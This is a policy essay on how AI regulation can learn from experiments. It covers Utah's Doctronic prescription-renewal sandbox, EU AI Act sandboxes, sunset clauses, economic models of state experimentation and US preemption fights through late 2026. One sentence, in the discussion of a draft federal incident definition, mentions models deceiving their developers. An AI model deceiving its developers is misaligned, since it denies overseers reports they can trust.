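Utah's best-documented experiment is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. State rules would normally prevent this, so Utah relaxed them for Doctronic under a contract it calls a regulatory mitigation agreement. The tool went live in January 2026, covering 191 common drugs and no controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal. In the second, Doctronic will check a 10% sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

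Doctronic published five months of results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. Doctors agreed with about 66 of those and asked for more information on the other six. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28, and doctors judged about nine of those decisions too cautious. Based on these results, the AI seems to make much the same decisions as doctors and to err towards caution, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

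Originally, Doctronic could apply to move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. If 250 renewals produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious error. With 250 renewals spread over 191 drugs, some drugs might hardly have been tested. The state has since changed the requirement to 250 renewals in each group of medications and removed two drugs from the list, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, but 250 is still a small number for detecting rare errors.

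The state made other changes after doctors objected. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and outside evaluators approved by the office will vet new ones. These changes partly address the worry about capture, which arises because an office that recruits companies to its programme has an interest in their success. The office also helps by publishing each agreement, including the figures that the company must report every month.

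Utah is already drafting a law based on the experience. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that the office posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. Under the bill, AI that treats patients before a clinician has reviewed its decision could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice. The bill also lists practices that don't count as meaningful review, such as checking only a sample of the AI's decisions or giving a clinician too many to judge properly. If legislators pass it by early March, Utah will have gone from a live pilot to a law in about 14 months.

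Officials have probably learned a good deal from the pilot about how to define supervision and assign blame, but they have learned less about whether patients benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but it means legislators may vote before they know what the state would gain.

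Doctronic has been talking to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder points out that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. Those states would benefit from also asking Utah for its own assessment, because a company can describe its pilot accurately and still leave out what a sceptical regulator would most want to know.

### Where findings get lost in Europe

The EU's AI Act originally required every member country to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. The amendments that postponed other parts of the Act also changed the sandbox rules. Two models describe how the Act is supposed to be improved through experience, and both help show where it might fail.

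*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into three levels. Companies are at the bottom. National regulators, standards bodies and EU advisory groups are in the middle. The European Commission is at the top, and it can revise some of the Act's details itself and propose changes to the rest.

Suppose a small company builds software to rank job applicants. The Act requires that people be able to oversee the software but doesn't specify exactly what this means in practice. The company enters a national sandbox, where it tries several designs and discusses them with the regulator. They might find that recruiters approve almost everything the software recommends unless the recruiters must first write down their own opinion. The company and the regulator include this finding in a joint exit report. Officials at the middle level notice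 the same problem in reports from other countries and tell the Commission, which changes its guidance.

An experiment's findings could get lost at any stage. Most companies that supply high-risk software for purposes such as hiring can certify it themselves, so they may never share what they learn. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, point out that sandboxes are designed mainly to help companies manage their own risks, and often to serve national industrial policy. Several countries might therefore study the same popular product, leaving a less profitable one unstudied.

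Even a well-written exit report has to reach the right people. In Ireland alone, Lewis and colleagues count ten bodies that supervise products under existing EU laws and nine that protect fundamental rights. If each country uses its own terms, officials may not realise that two reports describe the same problem. If only half of all useful findings were passed on at each of three handovers (company to regulator, regulator to EU body, and EU body to Commission), one in eight would reach the Commission.

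Which findings reach rule-makers may also depend on who benefits from them. Large multinational companies supply most of the experts who write technical standards, so a finding that would make their products more expensive may face more resistance than one that would simplify their paperwork. Job applicants can complain to a regulator or ask for an explanation, but the Act gives them little formal role in deciding what lessons to draw from their experience.

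Lewis and colleagues want authorities to publish their findings as open data in compatible formats. This should help prevent findings from being lost by accident, but it would help less when someone wants to withhold them. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn against settling the details too early. If a standard defined oversight as one person clicking "approve", companies would comply and stop looking for anything better. They argue that some legal uncertainty is useful while companies and regulators work out what a duty should mean. Companies that have to spend money on compliance may reasonably disagree, and the argument doesn't justify vague drafting. It is strongest when the law sets in advance when the experimenting will end.

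Both models are maps of how learning ought to happen. Neither measures how often a finding completes the journey, or how long it takes.

### Laws that expire and thresholds that move

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to review it. Utah's first AI law had one. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* reports that legislators extended the expiry date in 2025. In the same session, they limited the duty to disclose AI at the start of a conversation to "high-risk" subjects such as medical or financial advice. Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) reports that the sponsor said the original law had, in hindsight, been too broad. He may have been right, but this seems to have been his judgement after one year rather than a measured result.

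A rule's expiry date has to come after the evidence is available. In the original version of the invented chatbot rule, a two-year sunset clause would have forced a vote three months before the survey came out. Lawmakers learn even less from a sunset clause with no study attached. Massachusetts's election deepfake law expired after about ten weeks, and its expiry didn't show whether it had worked. Companies may also put off expensive changes if they expect a law to lapse soon.

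Legislators can let another body update numbers that are likely to go out of date. In the EU, the Commission can revise the threshold that decides which general-purpose models face the strictest duties. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. In California, the technology department can only recommend a new definition, and legislators then have to pass a bill. The EU's method is faster, but it gives companies a single office to lobby. Publishing the evidence for each change would make it harder to lobby quietly.

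### Collecting evidence without waiting for it

Gathering evidence through experiments could become an excuse to delay regulation. If legislators must prove a danger exists before they regulate it, and companies hold most of the relevant data, companies can block regulation by withholding that data. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, noting that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation.

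"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes that the first AI rules should be "evidence-seeking", meaning they should help people find and study the risks. Its 15 goals for such rules include model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. A state doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous before requiring its developer to report accidents, because the state would use those reports to find out whether it is.

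This is a good answer to the problem of delay, but only if legislators act on what they find. Under California's frontier law, a developer could report every incident for years while releasing increasingly dangerous models. Legislators could guard against this by specifying in the law what would trigger a stronger rule, such as a certain number of incidents or a failed audit.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Utah's office applies this idea to its sandbox by being more reluctant to test a product whose mistakes could do serious or lasting damage. By the same reasoning, legislators should act on weaker evidence when the danger is severe and wait for better evidence when a mistake would be easy to reverse.

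### What AI could speed up

AI could save legislators and researchers a lot of reading. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built *AI-Voyager*, a system that answers questions about 3,653 versions of AI bills, laws and strategies. In a test of 360 questions, it found 83% of the relevant passages on average, compared with 99% on a benchmark where it didn't have to find the right document first. The missing 17% matter because one overlooked exception can change what a law means. In a separate study, 24 people used the system to explore two AI bills and rarely opened the sources behind its answers. Legislative staff would need to check those sources more often.

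*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores how strongly a bill emphasises goals such as safety, civil rights or economic growth. Carvão, Adler and colleagues state that the tool doesn't assess effectiveness, so a legislator could use it to find ten bills with similar aims and still not know which to copy.

AI could help most with measurement. Searching for New York employers' audits took 155 students, and AI agents could now repeat that search every week. A city could then see within days whether a round of inspections had made employers comply. The city would still have to ask employers with no audit whether they use hiring software.

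In the faster version of the invented loop, waiting for the rule to take effect and for people to change their behaviour takes nine of the 18 months. AI can do little to shorten either wait, and it can't make a rare accident happen sooner or a legislature meet more often. But it can draft a copied bill in minutes, so it may speed up the spread of untested rules more than it speeds up learning.

Better evidence can't remove political obstacles either. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that even in Utah, the main AI accountability bill of 2026, H.B. 286, stalled after the White House called it "unfixable". The session ended on 6 March without a vote to pass it into law.

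## Would a single national rule help or hinder learning?

A national rule would probably help governments learn about the most capable AI models but make it harder to learn about hiring software or chatbots. Companies offer the same top models in every state, so separate state rules give researchers little to compare, while one national agency could collect every incident report. Employers and schools use AI under local conditions, and a single rule would stop researchers from comparing states. Since 2025 the federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, but most have kept doing so.

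### Why a state might wait for its neighbour

Brandeis assumed that some states would want to experiment, but Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that they will experiment too little. A state that tries a new policy bears the cost and the risk of failure, while every other state can copy a success without bearing either. A politician seeking re-election may therefore prefer to let another state go first.

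Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, describe the problem with simple payoffs. Suppose two identical states are each considering an experimental AI rule. An experiment costs a state $9 million and has a one-in-three chance of working. A rule that works is worth $36 million to any state that has it, and a state without one can copy its neighbour's. The table shows what a state can expect to gain:

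| | Neighbour experiments | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| State experiments | $11 million | $3 million |
| State waits | $12 million | $0 |

Suppose two states can each run an independent experiment that costs $9 million and has a one-third chance of success, and that if at least one succeeds, each state gains $36 million. A state should experiment if its neighbour doesn't, because the expected benefit is $12 million, which is more than the cost. If both experiment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5/9, and each state gains an average of $11 million after costs. But a state whose neighbour is already experimenting can expect $12 million by waiting, so only one state experiments. Together they then gain an average of $15 million instead of $22 million.

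The loss is much larger with 50 identical states. If the experiments succeed or fail independently, the country would gain most by running 11 of them. But once one state has started, a second experiment would add only $8 million to the expected gain of the state running it, which is less than the experiment costs, so the other 49 states wait.

A payment could fix this. In the two-state example, both states would experiment if a state that copied a success had to pay the state that developed it slightly more than $3 million. Callander and Harstad find that with the right payments, states making their own choices can reach the best possible outcome. A federal grant for experiments could have a similar effect without a national rule.

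### Experiments that nobody else can use

In the 2015 published version of their paper, Callander and Harstad also examine which experiments states choose. Suppose Oregon wants a strict chatbot rule and Idaho a light one. The two states together would do best if each tested a rule slightly more moderate than the one it wants, so that either would accept the other's rule if it worked. But Oregon has a reason to test a rule even stricter than the one it wants. Idaho won't want to copy that rule, so it will have to run its own experiment, which Oregon might then use.

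Their remedy is a central government that lets states experiment first and then makes all of them adopt one of the results. Imposing a single rule is wasteful at that stage, since it can force a state to give up a rule that suits it. But each state wants the country to adopt its own rule, so the prospect of a national rule gives it more reason to experiment and to choose something moderate. Callander called this a "clumsy central government" in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), and said its guidance was needed to get the most out of state laboratories.

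The remedy works only when experiments are more likely to fail than to succeed and the states are few and fairly similar. If each experiment has a one-in-three chance of success, a national rule can help two states but never three or more, because each state expects another to succeed and the federal government to pass on the result. With 50 states, the chance of success would have to be below 2%. The model is therefore a poor argument for a national rule in the United States, though it is still a good argument for payments.

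In other models, the case for central government gets stronger as the number of states grows. In Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), the central government runs the experiment itself and takes into account what every region will learn from it, but it can test only one policy at a time, everywhere at once. Cai and Treisman object in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007) that national governments can test different policies in different places and often do. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years. Strumpf thinks testing different policies in different regions is harder in practice, partly because voters may object if the government gives their region the least promising experiment.

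AI laws only partly fit these theories. States have passed chatbot and deepfake laws without waiting for each other, perhaps because politicians get credit for a new law long before anyone knows whether it works. Their laws are also very similar, rather than too different to copy. This is closer to another failure that Cai and Treisman describe, in which every local government picks the same promising experiment and none tries the alternatives.

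Free-riding is easier to see when states measure the effects of their laws. A state that pays for a good study of its chatbot law gets a small share of the benefit, while the 49 other states can read the study for free. Congress could pay for such studies without overriding any state law.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption worry mainly about cost. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A paper from the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published Londono's article, adds that companies never build some products because they spend the money on lawyers. It also questions whether states have enough technical staff to enforce complicated AI rules.

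The second worry is that one large state's rules can change the AI that everyone uses. The Cato paper calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after the Brussels effect. If California makes a bad rule, it also harms people in Ohio, who can't vote for the California legislators who wrote it.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of what state AI laws have cost companies overall. The Cato paper cites forecasts that AI could raise the world's GDP by 2–10%, but those don't show how much of that gain a state law would take away. Some of the most demanding duties, such as Colorado's, never took effect, so nobody could measure their costs.

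Counting laws also exaggerates the burden. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Most were narrow, and many regulated hardly anything. For example, 16 states set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research. The burden depends much more on how far the laws differ than on how many there are, and the three frontier laws differ little.

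Some supporters want a pause in state regulation, which they call a "learning period". Officials could watch how people use AI and which harms occur, giving later researchers a baseline if somebody collected the data. But a pause can't show whether any rule works, because there would be no rules to study. AI would also change a lot during the pause. Over three years, METR's time horizon would grow 35-fold at its older pace and 512-fold at its recent one.

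### The case for letting states differ

When states have different rules, researchers can compare the results. These comparisons matter most for AI that people use locally. Connecticut's employers are now responsible for discrimination by their software, while employers elsewhere may not be, so researchers could check whether hiring changed more in Connecticut. Under a single national rule, they would have to compare the country with its own past or with other countries, where much else is different.

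Letting states set their own rules also reduces the risk that the whole country ends up with a bad one. If Congress has a 30% chance of choosing a bad rule, everyone faces that 30% risk. If ten states choose separately with the same odds, three will choose badly on average, and the chance that all ten will is about six in a million. This calculation assumes that the states choose independently. If they copy the same template, the protection is much weaker than the number of laws suggests.

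A national regulator can also be slow or too strict, so companies that ask for a single regulator may come to regret it. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for holding back innovation, even though Congress wanted uniform rules in both industries.

The other argument for state laws is that Congress hasn't acted. For several years the alternative to them has been no law, rather than the good federal law that supporters of preemption compare them with. This is a strong argument against removing state rules before a replacement exists, but it is much less useful for deciding what Congress should do once it has one.

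### May one state experiment on the whole country?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thinks the Constitution already forbids some of these experiments. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he argues that no state may impose its laws on another. Developers train a frontier model once, over several months, and can't train a separate version for each state. A New York law that changes how they train it therefore governs people in every other state, who had no say in it. Frazier adds that New York doesn't gain power when Congress fails to act.

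He concedes that the legal basis is unsettled. Courts have drawn the principle from several different clauses, and the Supreme Court has said little about how to apply it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The case was about California's rules on pork from farms elsewhere, a problem fairly similar to the one with AI models.

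The objection also applies to some laws much more than others. New York's original ban on releasing unsafe models might have forced a developer to change its training. The frontier laws that three states eventually passed mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, which they can do without changing the model. A law on how employers in Illinois use hiring software regulates what happens in Illinois.

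Frazier would prefer companies to run the experiments, often within regulatory sandboxes. Companies can test safeguards faster than legislatures can, and on far more people. But they may not publish unflattering results, as New York City's missing bias audits suggest. Frazier himself says private governance tends to succeed only in competitive markets and may need new forms of cooperation with government.

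### From a 99–1 defeat to an executive order

The federal campaign against state AI laws began in Congress. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Senators feared that the moratorium would break the rules on what such bills may contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it to require compliance only from states that wanted money from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The threat to withhold highway money from states with a low drinking age was the same kind of coercion. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

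President Trump then tried without Congress. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), his executive order of December 2025 contained three main threats:

- The attorney general would create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome".
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered a problem.
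- States with AI laws could lose broadband money and other grants.

The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. EPIC, the privacy group that wants stronger rules in Colorado, contends that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A federal agency can sometimes displace state law, however, but only with power that Congress has given it. The order therefore had to work mostly by making states fear lawsuits or losing money.

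ABC News reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state under the order or withholding any money. In April, the Justice Department had asked to join a lawsuit against Colorado that the company xAI had already started.

### How much did the order change?

If the order worked, states should have become more cautious after December 2025, especially about laws that the White House hadn't promised to leave alone.

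| State | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Delayed its law on high-risk AI | Replaced it with a narrower law |
| New York | Legislature passed a frontier bill | Governor signed it, and legislators narrowed it |
| California | Passed a frontier law | Kept it |
| Illinois | No frontier law | Passed one that added audits |
| Connecticut | A broad AI bill had died in 2024 | Passed a broad AI law |
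| Utah | No general AI accountability law | A bill stalled after the White House objected |

The national pattern doesn't fit the prediction. One state had a frontier law before the order and three have one now, even though these laws were an obvious target. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. When a reporter asked the sponsor of the Illinois bill about the threat, she replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The many new chatbot laws are weaker evidence against the prediction, because most of them protect children and the White House had exempted such laws.

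States had also begun to narrow their bills well before the order. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in July that several bills on frontier AI were moving from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over California's SB 1047. By then, politicians in Virginia, Texas and Colorado had backed away from broad laws on high-risk AI.

The order probably mattered more in particular cases. Utah is the clearest example, though its Republican legislators may have cared more about a Republican president's disapproval than about the order's legal threats. A Vermont sponsor cited the order as a reason to word an election deepfake bill precisely. In Colorado, the Justice Department's support for xAI may have sped up the final step of a retreat already under way.

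The order may still have had some effect elsewhere. Some legislators may have quietly dropped a bill, and more states might have passed frontier laws if the president had said nothing. But the order explains very little of what states did in 2026. Where it did succeed, nobody learned anything about AI rules, because a legislature that gives in to a threat doesn't find out whether its rule would have worked.

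### What Congress is considering

Proposals in Congress have become much less hostile to state laws:

| Proposal | Date | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation |
| Great American AI Act, draft | June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws aimed at developing AI models |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | July 2026 | Overrides new laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models |
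| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | December 2026 | Leave stronger state laws in place |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Its three-year ban on state laws covered those "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the ban could have displaced all three state frontier laws but would have left chatbot laws in place.

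The draft might have helped governments learn by requiring companies to report some near misses. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident must usually have caused harm, but the federal definition didn't require any, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Near misses are more common than disasters, and officials could have learned from them sooner. But the definition left out cases of models deceiving their developers.

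The ban would also have stopped a state experiment before it produced results. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and a ban beginning in January 2027 would have lasted until the end of 2029. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

In July, its sponsors and four other members introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, says this version generally preserved states' power over how people deploy and use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators in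 September were still combining broad preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

By December, preemption had disappeared from the three leading frontier bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, including one Republican, published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

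A national minimum would let states keep experimenting, but only with stricter rules. Illinois could find out whether audits catch problems that the national regulator misses. No state could test whether a lighter rule works just as well, so researchers would find it harder to tell whether the minimum was too high. That limit seems acceptable for frontier models, where the harm from a rule that is too weak could be enormous, but it would be harder to justify for photo-editing labels.

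None of these bills is close to becoming law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory in November's elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork. Democrats will hold both chambers from January but will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### When Congress has stepped in before

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that, with earlier technologies, Congress rarely overrode state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress can't ban state laws in a field unless it regulates the private companies or people involved. The ten-year moratorium was therefore unusual. Preemption has tended to come after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before states become attached to them, when companies would rather face one federal rule than fifty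 state ones.

| Subject | What states did | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California set limits, then New York and Pennsylvania considered their own | Allowed national limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, except California's |
| Nutrition labels | Many states considered labelling bills in the late 1980s | Set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change |
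| Genetically modified food | Vermont required labels, and about half the states had similar proposals | Replaced Vermont's rule with a much weaker one within a month of its start |

Nuclear power and aviation took a different route. In those industries, Congress acted largely because of accidents and the need for national expertise.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no need for broad preemption. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models, especially where national security was at stake. Three states have since passed frontier laws that barely conflict. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" may delay a national law, because companies have less reason to ask Congress for one rule if the states give them something close to it. Colorado, the one state that might have played Vermont's role, has replaced its law. Chatbot rules look more like the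 earlier cases, because a dozen states already disagree about how often to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

The food case is a poor model for learning, because Congress acted before anyone could find out how shoppers responded to Vermont's labels. With cars, Congress let a state experiment. California could seek permission to set its own emission limits, and in 1977 Congress let other states adopt them. Congress could treat frontier AI similarly by setting national rules for incident reports while letting Illinois keep its audits. This wouldn't allow a clean comparison between states, since the models are the same everywhere, but officials could check whether the auditors found problems that the companies had left out of their reports.
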